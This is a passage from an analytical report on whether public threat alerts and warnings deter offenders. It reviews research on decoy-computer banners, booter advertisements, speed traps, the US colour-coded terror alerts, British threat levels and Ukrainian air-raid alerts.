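Even so, an enemy who understood the officials' reasoning could exploit it. Suppose a public alert costs 2 and saves 8 if the story behind it is true. Officials should then respond to any source whose stories are true at least a quarter of the time. The enemy can therefore plant three false stories for every true one, and officials will still respond. Their four alerts will cost 8 and save 8, so the false stories will cancel the benefit of the true one. If the enemy plants one more false story, officials should ignore the source entirely, including its true stories.

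This is the guard bluff with the roles reversed. Officials can protect themselves by looking for a second source before going public, or by sending a private warning first. A private warning still has drawbacks, but it frightens no passengers, uses up no public trust and reveals less to the enemy. Either step takes time, which officials may not have if the story is true.

### When a delay is worth buying

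Delaying an attack helps only if something changes while the attacker waits. Otherwise he returns to the same defences with the same chance of success. In the opening example, he risks arrest while he waits. The official's expected loss from an attack under ordinary security is 0.7 × 20 = 14, and the table shows what happens if she announces an alert of fixed length.

| Length of alert | What the attacker does | Expected loss from the attack | Total if the alert costs 1 a week | Total if it costs 2 a week |
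|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks at once | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 week | Waits | 12.6 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| 2 weeks | Waits | 11.3 | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| 3 weeks | Waits | 10.2 | 13.2 | 16.2 |
| 4 weeks | Gives up | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A short alert saves barely more than it costs, or even less, because the attacker waits until it ends. Nearly all the benefit comes from an alert longer than he is willing to wait. Even the four-week alert may save nothing, since the plot may not exist. If each week of alert costs 2, the four weeks cost 8 and save 14 if the plot is real, so the alert is worth issuing only if the chance of a real plot is above 57%. If each week costs 1, the chance need only be above 29%.

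Public fatigue can make passengers pay less attention to an alert. If the alert then raises the chance of stopping an attacker only to 45%, an attacker who expects it to last four weeks attacks at once. The official's loss from the attack is 11. If the alert stays in place for all four weeks, it adds a loss of 1 a week, and the total of 15 is worse than issuing no alert.

Delaying an attack is more worthwhile when the defender uses the time to make lasting improvements. If builders use a two-week alert to install barriers that keep the chance of stopping the attacker at 55% afterwards, he gains nothing by waiting and gives up as soon as he knows about them. Delay also helps when the target soon becomes less valuable to the attacker. If a successful attack is worth 10 to him on a crowded holiday and only 6 the week after, a one-week wait leaves him an expected gain of less than 0.1. The Independence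 Day warnings of 2015 had this advantage, whatever the intelligence behind them.

An official can also wait before issuing a warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to warn her superiors at once or wait until she knows more. Her best choice depends on how likely each scenario is, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how much time her superiors need to respond. The paper applies the model to the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It argues that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, but that people misread it at the time.

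After a quiet fortnight, an official deciding whether to end an alert may not be able to tell whether the plotter has given up or is waiting for her to announce that the alert is over. In that case, she can lower the alert but keep some hidden guards on duty for a while, so that he can't take the announcement as a sign that they have left.

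## Do warnings change what offenders do?

Terrorist attacks are too rare for researchers to test warnings in a trial, so the field evidence comes from more common offences, such as breaking into computers, looking for illegal pornography, buying cheap cyberattacks and speeding.

### Banners on decoy computers

In a series of American experiments, researchers put decoy computers on a university's network and waited for intruders. Each machine rejected every login until the intruder had tried a set number of times (between 150 and 200 in one trial), then let them in. About half the machines, chosen at random, then displayed a banner. In the earlier trials, the banner said that the owners prohibited unauthorised use, monitored the system and might pass evidence of crime to the police. The intruder could keep using the machine for 30 days.

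*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments comparing computers with and without a warning banner. The first covered 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, and the second 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. Intruders who saw the banner did not leave at once, and they came back as often as the others, but their visits were shorter. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives a slightly lower count of intrusions for the first experiment, which works out at about 12 per computer with a banner and 10 per computer without. That difference was not statistically significant, and it is no evidence that the banner kept intruders away.

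Criminologists use the term *restrictive deterrence* when an offender carries on but changes his behaviour to lower his risk of being caught. A computer intruder who leaves sooner may do less damage, although he doesn't need long to install a back door for later use.

In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested a shorter message that said only that the system was under continuous surveillance. Across 660 computers, the banner did not significantly affect whether intruders typed commands on their first visit or whether they came back. Among longer first visits, though, intruders who saw the banner were less likely to type commands. Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support" for restrictive deterrence. Even that may be too strong, because if banners shorten visits, as the earlier experiments found, the people who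 stay long despite a banner may differ from those who stay long without one.

Summaries of the next trial disagree. According to CrimeSolutions, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) reports that it made some intruders less likely to enter commands for either purpose. These findings can both be right, because the banner affected only the intruders who used ordinary accounts. They made up 138 of the 553 recorded intrusions, and the other 415 came through administrator accounts, which give full control of a computer. If the banner cut the share of intruders entering commands by 20 percentage points in the smaller group and had no effect in the larger one, the overall fall would be 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance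 in a trial of that size.

An intruder with an administrator account may have less to fear because he can delete the records of what he did, or he may be a more determined hacker. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because intruders weren't randomly assigned to account types. It also used 502 computers, the same number as the second experiment of 2014, so the two papers probably analyse the same machines and aren't independent evidence.

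CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "ineffective", which is fair if their purpose is to make intruders leave. But *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) mentions a criticism that applies to all these trials: they cannot distinguish people from bots. A banner can't deter a program that guesses passwords, so if many of the intruders were programs, the trials understate the effect on people.

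### Messages to people looking for illegal material

CrimeSolutions gives its top rating, "effective", to warnings that reach people before they open illegal or nearly illegal sexual material. In one trial it reviewed, Jeremy Prichard and colleagues built a fake website advertising "barely legal" pornography, because they could not lawfully or ethically use images of child abuse as bait. Of 419 people who tried to reach the site, 100 went straight to its landing page. The others first saw one of four warnings: that viewing the material could harm them, that it could harm victims, that police could trace internet addresses, or that the material might be illegal.

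Between 38% and 52% of visitors turned back at the landing page when they saw a warning, depending on the message, compared with 27% of those who saw none. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch research institute, says deterrent messages halved access to the site. That overstates the result, because even the best message cut the share who tried to enter by only about a third, from 73% to 48%. CrimeSolutions reports another comparison in which 43% of people clicked "enter" after a warning, compared with 60% without one.

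Fear of the police doesn't seem to explain all of this. Another trial, of 474 men aged 18 to 30, included messages that offered therapy instead of threatening arrest. Between 35% and 47% of the men who saw one of the trial's messages tried to enter, compared with three-quarters of those who saw none. Suojellaan Lapsia, a Finnish child-protection organisation, reports a much larger experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymous Tor network. Over 140 days, more than 3 million searches for terms associated with child abuse material triggered a message with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. A neutral message drew the fewest clicks on the link, and a message about harm drew the most.

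Clicks on a self-help link don't show how many people stopped searching. The fake websites have a similar limitation, because a visitor who turned back could have gone to a different site.

### Advertisements against paid cyberattacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called "booters" sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to disconnect a rival from an online game. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), said that many booters claim to be lawful and that many would-be customers are eager to believe them.

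From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy servers to count attacks by the victim's country, on the reasonable assumption that attackers often pick victims in their own country. They indexed attacks in both Britain and the United States to 100 in June 2016. In 2017 attacks grew with a slope of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. During the campaign the British slope fell to −0.1, while the American one rose to 6.8. Attacks on victims in Britain stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began to grow again.

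The result is striking, but other events happened at the same time. On 19 December 2017, just before the campaign, a British court sentenced a teenager linked to a large booter called vDOS, and attacks on Britain fell by 20% for three weeks. That drop was too brief to explain why attacks stayed flat for half a year. The home visits that Moneva and Leukfeldt mention are a stronger alternative explanation. The agency's officers were visiting young people they suspected of involvement, who would learn from a visit, but not from an advertisement, that the police knew their names.

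Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing each country with similar ones that ran no advertisements. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones. Some of the later advertisements may have been weaker because they appealed to what friends would think, whereas the British ones had all stressed the law.

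The study could also have missed a modest effect. Records from one booter suggest that about 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If advertisements stopped a fifth of Dutch customers, attacks on Dutch targets would fall by only about a tenth, well within the study's margin of error. Its results make the British success seem less certain, but they don't show that such advertisements fail.

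Disrupting booter services had clearer effects than warning their customers. After the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses in December 2018, recorded attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. When a popular hacking forum closed its booter section in 2016, attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. Police action can also provoke offenders. After Dutch police led the operation against the booter Webstresser in April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals.

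More recent operations combine all these methods. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest takedown of booters so far. British and Dutch police bought search advertisements, the National Crime Agency asked Google at least 25 times to remove booters from its results, and Dutch officers posted notices in chat channels that customers used. Combining methods may well be sensible policing, but it makes the effect of the advertisements nearly impossible to isolate.

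### Announced speed traps

Between 2000 and 2003, police in Eastern Flanders, Belgium, gave drivers a much more precise warning by announcing which stretches of motorway they would check with radar, and roughly when. They fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it almost mechanically, so announced and unannounced days were otherwise alike. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, used records of about 6.5 million cars to compare speeds on the two kinds of day.

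On an announced stretch, police typically watched one direction for about half of a six-hour period, so a driver had a 20% to 25% chance of passing a working radar, compared with 1% to 2% on other days. The announcements reduced the share of drivers going fast enough for a ticket by 2% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model.

Those reductions are small for such a large increase in risk. If the fine were €100, the expected cost of speeding on one of the motorways would rise from less than €1 to about €20, yet at least four in five of the drivers who would normally have sped still did. Some had probably not heard the announcement, and others may have been willing to risk a fine to get home sooner.

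Eeckhout and colleagues justify such announcements much as Lazear does. Their argument depends on the same condition as at the ten stations, that offenders can't easily move to an unguarded place. Belgian drivers could have left the motorway, but slowing down by 20 km/h over a 40 km stretch added about three minutes to their trip, less than a detour on country roads would have.

Some criminologists hope that a crackdown will deter offenders even after it ends. Eeckhout and colleagues cite Lawrence Sherman, who recommended publicising crackdowns and then ending them in secret. German police, by contrast, hold large speed checks that the media announce beforehand, and drivers know the checks will last only one day. Bauernschuster and Rekers (2022), in *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, found that accidents and casualties fell by 8% on those days and returned to normal immediately afterwards.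 Drivers slowed down to avoid fines, and the accompanying information about the dangers of speeding made no difference. They behaved much like an attacker who waits for an alert to end, although an attacker would not know exactly when that would happen.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* describes an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan in which police stations set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, either always at the best location or rotating among three. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers could learn where a fixed checkpoint was and avoid it. The police made no official announcement, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*, which adds that the benefit lasted beyond the campaign. But the trial tested only the effect of unpredictability, so announcing that checkpoints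 were moving around might have worked just as well.

### Terror alerts and car thieves

In *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, Klick and Tabarrok (2005) used real public threat alerts to study whether more police reduce crime, not whether alerts affect terrorists. The effect of police is hard to measure because places with a lot of crime also hire a lot of police. Terror alerts helped get around this problem because they put more officers on the streets of Washington for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime.

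Between March 2002 and July 2003, the colour-coded alert rose from "elevated" to "high" four times, for 65 days in all. On those days Washington had about seven fewer crimes a day, a fall of 6.6%. Crime fell by about 15% in the police district that contains the National Mall, the White House and Congress. It fell less in the other districts, and that fall was not statistically significant.

Most of the reduction around the Mall was in thefts of cars and from cars, which fell by 2.4 a day, or about 30% compared with an ordinary day. Klick and Tabarrok report a fall of 43% because they divide by the average on high-alert days. Violent crime did not change.

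These results are better credited to the extra policing during high alerts than to the announcement itself. The police sent out more patrols, lengthened shifts and switched on cameras around the Mall. Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that officers moved from three eight-hour shifts to two twelve-hour shifts, which would put 50% more officers on the street at any time, but the department would not confirm it. A car thief has little reason to fear a terrorism warning unless it brings more police to the area where he works. The whole city heard the alert, but crime fell mainly where the extra officers had most to protect.

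Midday Metro ridership, a rough measure of tourism, fell by less than 3%, so the alert does not seem to have emptied the streets of potential victims. Klick and Tabarrok also point to an earlier study of Buenos Aires by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky. After a bombing at the main Jewish centre in 1994, police guarded Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. Car theft fell by 75% on the guarded blocks and hardly at all one or two blocks away, although people on all these blocks knew about the bombing.

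Alerts and extra police always came together in Washington, so the figures can't rule out that the announcement alone had some effect. To measure that effect, someone would have to compare ordinary days with days that had an alert but no extra police.

### Why some offenders took more notice

The offenders in these studies differed in what they could verify, what they stood to lose and how committed they already were.

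| Offenders | What they could verify | What they stood to lose | Commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders on decoy computers | Very little | Little, if the police couldn't trace them | Already inside | Shorter visits, but no fewer |
| Visitors to a fake pornography site | Very little | Reputation, perhaps arrest | One click | 38–52% turned back, against 27% without a warning |
| People searching for booters | That the attacks were illegal | A police visit or a criminal record | Some only curious | Growth stopped in Britain; mixed results elsewhere |
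| Belgian drivers | Radar checks, from experience | A fine | A few minutes saved | 2–19% less speeding |
| Thieves near the National Mall | Police on the street | Arrest | Could wait for another day | About 15% less crime, with no warning aimed at them |

In the models of alerts, deterrence depends mostly on whether the attacker believes the message, but belief clearly isn't enough. Belgian drivers had excellent reasons to believe the police, and most of those inclined to speed did so anyway. A warning can also work without proof. Visitors to the fake website could not check whether anyone was tracing them, yet many left, perhaps because they lost almost nothing by leaving or because the message made them ashamed.

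Offenders' commitment seems to explain more, although the studies measured different things and the offenders differed in several ways. The intruders saw their banner only after they had broken in, whereas the pornography warnings and the booter advertisements reached people who were still looking. A man who has already built a bomb is more like the intruders, even though he risks far more if the police catch him. A public alert is more likely to deter someone who is still considering an attack, but officials are least likely to hear about it when such a person changes his mind.

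## What did national terrorism alerts and public intelligence warnings achieve?

The United States ran a colour-coded system of public terrorism alerts from 2002 to 2011. We can learn a good deal from it about how police forces, companies and voters respond to alerts, but very little about how terrorists respond.

### The colour-coded alerts

In the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials issued a series of vague warnings. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) quotes Gordon Johndroe, a former official in the White House Office of Homeland Security, who recalled that people had no baseline for judging whether the threat was greater than it had been the week before.

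Tom Ridge, who ran that office, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System on 12 March 2002. It had five risk levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). It started at yellow and never went lower. Kirby (2013), in *A Critical Geography of the Homeland Security Advisory System (2002-2011)*, counts eight rises to orange and one to red. The first five orange alerts covered the whole country, and the last three only particular places or industries. The red alert, in August 2006, applied to flights from Britain after police in London broke up a plot.

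The system bound only federal agencies. States, cities and companies chose their own responses, and many took extensive measures at first. According to Kirby, state and local governments added police patrols, tightened security at certain sites and searched vehicles. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) reports that Phoenix put its police on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002. In March 2003, when an orange alert coincided with the invasion of Iraq, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security. The federal government reimbursed part of the cost, but only for places that held certain security grants. Rural communities with no obvious terrorist threat found the national alerts confusing and expensive.

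The response soon faded. Phoenix did not repeat its unusual measures, and Utah, which had raised its own alert level the first time, kept it at yellow during later orange alerts. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close its borders during a red alert, but the state's 2004–05 report on security preparations mentioned the colour system only once, in passing.

Even willing managers had trouble working out what to do. The advisory issued with the orange alert of May 2003 listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, railways, bridges, tunnels and financial institutions as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In two national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, agencies were unsure what they or anyone else should do during a red alert. One major city planned to evacuate people into a neighbouring state without telling that state, which planned to close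 its highways.

### Persuading people who don't have to obey

Shapiro and Cohen trace much of this failure to American federalism. The federal government had no legal power to order a governor or a chemical company to post guards during an alert, so it had to convince them that the guards were worth the money. It could have done so by sharing its intelligence or by earning enough trust that they would take its word, but the colour system did neither.

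They set out the manager's decision using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. After an alert, the chance of an attack is

(chance of an alert before an attack × prior chance of an attack) ÷ overall chance of an alert.

Dividing the result by the number of sites the alert covers gives the chance that the attack will hit a given site. The manager should pay for protection if it costs less than that chance times the loss from an attack.

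Suppose the prior chance of an attack in a given month is 2%. A trusting manager thinks officials would issue an alert before 80% of attacks and in 5% of months without an attack. After an alert, she puts the chance of an attack at 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25%. A suspicious manager thinks officials would issue an alert before only half of attacks and in 30% of months without an attack, perhaps for political reasons. After an alert, he puts the chance at 0.01 ÷ 0.304, or about 3.3%. An attack would cost either manager's site $50 million, and guards who could prevent it cost $5,000.

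| Manager | Sites covered by the alert | Expected loss without guards | Hires guards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1,000 | $12,300 | Yes |
| Suspicious | 1,000 | $1,600 | No |
| Suspicious | 10 | $164,000 | Yes |

A narrower alert can therefore make up for a lack of trust. Shapiro and Cohen still prefer to rely on trust, because specific information may expose an informer and may lead managers at unnamed sites to relax, even though attackers can switch to those sites. To deter an attacker who can switch, an alert has to persuade managers at most of the possible targets to act. If he picks at random among the unguarded sites in a group of 100 similar ones, each unguarded site has about a 1% chance of being hit when 10 sites have guards, and a 20% chance when 95 do. Managers therefore have a strong reason to hire guards only once most other sites have them.

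Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the government instead negotiate protective measures with states, cities and companies before any alert. A colour alone would call only for cheap steps, such as updating telephone lists. The government could then add specific measures for a region, such as doubling the guards at certain plants. Each measure would require an agreed standard of intelligence, which would be higher for more expensive measures. A manager asked to double her guards could then infer how serious the evidence was without seeing it. The proposal draws on research into "procedural fairness", which finds that people who can't judge whether an authority is trustworthy are more willing to comply if its procedures seem fair. Shapiro and Cohen suggested starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas and making participation a condition of federal grants.

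The plan resembles the binding rules that Sawada and colleagues proposed for military signals, and both depend on officials following the rules. In September 2003 the Department of Homeland Security decided to raise the alert level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. After the London bombings of July 2005, it raised the level for public transport even though Secretary Michael Chertoff said it had "no specific, credible information" about such an attack. A month later it lowered the level for lack of specific threats. Managers who had negotiated a standard would still have to take officials' word that the secret evidence met it.

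Getting people to negotiate could also be hard. The designers of the colour system planned to give agencies and local officials a year to propose measures for each level, but the agencies were busy and never drew up the protocols.

### Were the alerts political?

In an August 2004 poll, three months before the presidential election, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using alerts for political reasons. Howard Dean, who had sought the Democratic nomination, said on television that President George W. Bush played the terrorism "trump card" whenever something went badly for him.

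Shapiro and Cohen describe one clear case in which officials set the alert level for reasons other than the threat. In February 2003, officials lowered it from orange to yellow so that they could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. An anonymous official explained that a red alert could cause panic. This was manipulation, but it doesn't look like an attempt to win votes.

Alerts may nevertheless have helped President Bush. Shapiro and Cohen cite a 2004 study by the sociologist Robb Willer, which found that Bush's approval rating rose by about 2.75 percentage points after major terrorism warnings, allowing for the economy and other events. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, which is harder to explain as a judgement on his security policy. The average gain after rises in the colour level alone was 3 points, but that figure rests on a handful of alerts,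 one of which came as the Iraq war began. Even if alerts caused the whole gain, voters might have rallied behind Bush after honest warnings. The study therefore suggests that the administration had a political incentive to issue alerts, but does not show that it acted on that incentive.

Evidence about motive comes mostly from Ridge. He said in 2005 that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the alert level and that his side had answered, "For that?" Shapiro and Cohen read this as tacit confirmation of political pressure, but Ridge did not mention politics in that remark and could have been describing an argument about weak intelligence. In August 2004 he had said that his department did not "do politics". In a 2009 memoir, however, he wrote that two cabinet colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 election, and that he had wondered whether politics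 was the reason. Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, denied that politics had played a part. The level was not raised, so Ridge's suspicion concerns an alert that was never issued.

### The American replacement and the British levels

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded alerts in 2011. Grossman found in her May 2015 thesis that the system had not yet issued an alert. The Department of Homeland Security later added "bulletins", which can describe general dangers without a specific threat, and issued them much more often. A notice reported in Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* was the seventh since January 2021.

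In June 2025, after the United States joined Israel's conflict with Iran, the Department of Homeland Security warned of possible cyberattacks, violence and antisemitic hate crimes but said there were no specific credible threats to the country, according to Iowa Homeland Security's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel Iran Conflict* (2025). HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticized the department for issuing no alert in the first two days after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In Newswav's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office*, Tom Warrick, a former counterterrorism official in the department, called the continued silence "baffling". People can't tell from silence whether officials see no danger or have decided not to talk about it.

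Britain kept its threat levels secret until 1 August 2006, though Shapiro and Cohen still described them as secret a year later. When the government began publishing the national level, it said it would not announce protective measures, to avoid telling terrorists "what we know and what we are doing about it". MI5 explained that a change in the national level would not necessarily change security at particular sites.

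Britain publishes its estimate of the danger but keeps its defences secret, whereas the official at the ten stations deterred attackers by publishing how many guards she had. MI5's stated reasons for publishing the estimate do not include deterrence.

| | American colours, 2002–2011 | American advisory system, from 2011 | British levels, public since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Attorney General, later the Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre |
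| What the notice describes | Likelihood and severity combined | A threat, or general conditions in a bulletin | Likelihood only |
| When it ends | No fixed date | On a stated date | No fixed date, but regular review |
| Latest position | Abolished | June 2025 bulletin expired in September 2025 | Severe in September 2026 |

Britain's arrangement is better protected against political misuse because analysts set the threat level and then inform ministers. In a letter to Parliament about the April 2026 rise, the security minister stressed that the assessment was independent (Jarvis, 2026, *UK National Threat Level*).

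Britain's threat level also tends to stay near the top of its scale. According to Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*, it has mostly stood at severe since 2006 and has never fallen below substantial. The 2026 rise to severe was the first change in more than four years. Shropshire Fire and Rescue Service's *UK Terrorism Threat Level Raised to SEVERE* called the rise precautionary and said there was no intelligence of an imminent attack. The level was still severe on 22 September, when Counter Terrorism Policing published *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

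The Times of Israel's *UK spy chief* explains that "severe" means an attack is highly likely within the next six months. A forecast with a time limit is easier to check than a warning of "high risk", though it would still look wrong if the attack were deterred.

### Did any alert deter an attack?

Shapiro and Cohen found that none of the eight orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Officials publicly linked only the August 2004 alert to later arrests, in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them. Nobody Shapiro and Cohen interviewed thought the colour system had been effective.

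The cell that bombed Bali in October 2002 changed its plans because of security. It had first considered attacking the American embassy in Jakarta, but its surveillance showed that the building was well protected. The attackers responded to the security they saw rather than to an announcement, and they went on to kill people elsewhere.

Most claims that alerts deter attacks describe how alerts should work. The Department of Homeland Security said its colour-coded alerts would prompt protective measures that reduced the likelihood or impact of an attack. Maxwell suggested that vigilance might have stopped an attack in July 2015, but pointed to no actual plot. Neither Willer's study of approval ratings nor Klick and Tabarrok's study of ordinary crime tested whether alerts deterred terrorists.

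Testing whether alerts prevent attacks is difficult because officials issue them when they think the danger has risen. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 2% in an ordinary month and 20% in a dangerous one. Officials issue alerts in every dangerous month and only in dangerous months, and each alert halves the risk to 10%. A simple comparison of months with and without alerts would suggest that alerts make attacks five times as likely, even though they halve the risk in the months when they are issued.

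Alerts issued just after an attack can seem more effective than they are. Britain raised its terrorism threat level to severe in November 2020, the day after an attack in Vienna, and again in November 2021, the day after a bombing in Liverpool. According to MI5, the level returned to substantial about three months later in each case. Attacks are rare, so three months without one would have been likely even if the alert had deterred no one.

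There are also far too few alerts. Suppose eight alerts each last a month and no attack occurs during any of them.

| Explanation | Chance of an attack during each alert | Chance that all eight pass quietly |
|---|---|---|
| The threats were real and the alerts had no effect | 20% | 17% |
| The threats were real and the alerts halved the risk | 10% | 43% |
| The alerts were mistakes made in ordinary months | 2% | 85% |
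| Every attacker waited for the alert to end | 0% | 100% |

Eight quiet alerts would be some evidence that alerts deter rather than do nothing, but they would fit error or delay better still.

Researchers could separate these explanations using seized messages, interrogations and trial evidence, which might show that a plotter dropped or postponed his plan after reading about an alert. If attackers just wait, attacks should become more common after alerts end. If the alert was a mistake, a later review of the intelligence should find no serious plot, provided the reviewers aren't swayed by knowing that no attack happened.

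The best test would compare alerts with occasions when officials nearly issued one but decided against it. Ridge's "For that?" implies that there were some. If plots went ahead more often after these near misses than after alerts based on similar intelligence, that would be good evidence of deterrence. As with the Washington crime figures, researchers would also have to separate the effect of the announcement from that of any extra guards. They would need roughly 200 alerts and 200 near misses to reliably distinguish a 20% attack rate from a 10% one. The United States had too few alerts for this, with eight orange alerts in five years, but Israel might have enough cases, since it issued 578 specific warnings in 2005.

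### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

The American disclosures about Russia in 2021 and 2022 are easier to judge in one respect, because Russia did invade Ukraine, on 24 February 2022. In December 2021 American officials described Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January they said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxy forces as a pretext for war. On 3 February they warned of a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners.

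The disclosures about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine did little to change what Russia could expect to gain by invading. It already had a large army around Ukraine, and President Joe Biden had said that he would not send American troops to fight there. That left mostly deterrence by punishment, through the threat of sanctions. The disclosures may have affected the timing of the invasion. Press reports named 16 February 2022 as a likely date, and Russian officials mocked the prediction when the day passed quietly. Either Russia had postponed the attack or the date was wrong, and the warning looked like a false alarm until Russia invaded eight days later.

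The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Open Secrets* (2023) that the disclosures helped Washington rally allies and coordinate sanctions, and made it harder for other countries to use Russian falsehoods as an excuse. This is plausible, since major sanctions followed within days of the invasion, although the shock of the attack would have pushed governments towards them anyway.

The disclosures did not convince every ally before the invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, acknowledged in March 2022 that the Americans had been right and that French intelligence had thought an invasion would cost Russia too much. As with the colour alerts, US officials had to either share their evidence or rely on trust. False claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had damaged that trust, and officials often released their conclusions without the evidence behind them. When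 a reporter asked for proof of the planned video, the State Department's spokesman offered little beyond the fact that the government had declassified the information.

The video never appeared. Exposure may have made it useless, or Russia may have dropped the idea for other reasons. The disclosures probably made staged incidents less convincing abroad, but Moscow still had a pretext in its claim to be stopping a "genocide" in eastern Ukraine.

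An accurate warning should make people more willing to believe the next one. In the earlier example, one unfulfilled warning cut people's trust in the warning system from 80% to 60%, whereas a fulfilled warning would have raised it to 93%. But people should not extend that trust to every judgement the same agencies make. American officials foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they also feared that Kyiv could fall within days, which did not happen.

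The publicity harmed Ukraine before it brought any benefit. On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the country's economy.

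## When do alerts protect the public, and when do they only alarm it?

The warnings that Zelensky complained about told Ukrainians that war might be coming but gave them little to do about it. By March 2022 they were getting air-raid alerts on their phones, which clearly meant they should take shelter immediately. Decades of research on floods, tornadoes and chemical accidents help explain why an air-raid alert gets people to act and a general warning mostly doesn't.

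### From hearing to acting

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, drew on more than 200 studies to describe what has to happen before a warning protects anyone. A person must hear the warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to her, choose a response and carry it out. Along the way she usually tries to confirm the warning, for instance by phoning a friend or looking out of the window.

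Lindell and Perry (2012) add in *The Protective Action Decision Model* that before people act, they judge the threat, the protective actions open to them, and the authorities and others involved. People who are unsure at any stage of this decision stop to look for more information, and if the warning is vague, they may keep looking until it is too late to act. A very credible or powerful source can sometimes get people to skip these stages and leave.

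Warnings can fail at the first step, which is reaching people. Before a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings that missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. A national threat level usually fails later. Most people hear that the level is "severe" and many believe it, but few conclude that they themselves are in danger, and those few have no obvious way to respond. The invented percentages below illustrate how much this matters. Each row gives the share of people who complete a step, out of those who completed the previous one.

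| Step | National threat level | Air-raid alert for one district |
|---|---|---|
| Hear it | 90% | 90% |
| Understand it | 90% | 90% |
| Believe it | 80% | 80% |
| Think it applies to them | 10% | 80% |
| Know what to do, and do it | 20% | 90% |
| Share of everyone who acts | 1.3% | 47% |

Only 2% of people would act on the threat level even if everyone heard, understood and believed it. More publicity or trust therefore does little good unless officials can also say who is in danger and what those people should do.

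Mileti and Peek (2000) report that people respond to warnings in much the same way whether the danger is a flood, an explosion or a toxic chemical. They take shelter or leave when they believe they are in imminent danger and that the action fits the circumstances. There is no obvious reason to expect the public to respond differently to terrorism.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best measurements of how people respond to warnings of attack come from Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) combined the times and places of more than 3,000 alerts with location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of the connected population. They compared people's movement in the ten minutes before each alert and the half-hour after it, from March to September 2022. Movement was not unusual before an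 alert, but people moved further and faster immediately afterwards.

The response was much weaker by the summer. Phones also record altitude, and the drop in altitude that followed alerts in the spring had shrunk to roughly zero, which suggests that people were not going down to a cellar instead of running to a distant shelter. The response fell just as much among people who were away from home throughout, so the decline is not explained by people staying at home and keeping two walls between themselves and the street, as the government advised. It also fell about equally in areas with many false alarms and areas with few, so people had not simply learned that many alerts were false.

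In the later months, the public's response to alerts fell further where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues call this alert fatigue, but they describe the extra decline as marginal, so fatigue probably isn't the whole explanation. If they are right, even an accurate warning system can wear people out. Better explanations and better intelligence can slow the loss of trust after unfulfilled warnings, but they would not help people who still believe the alerts and are tired of them.

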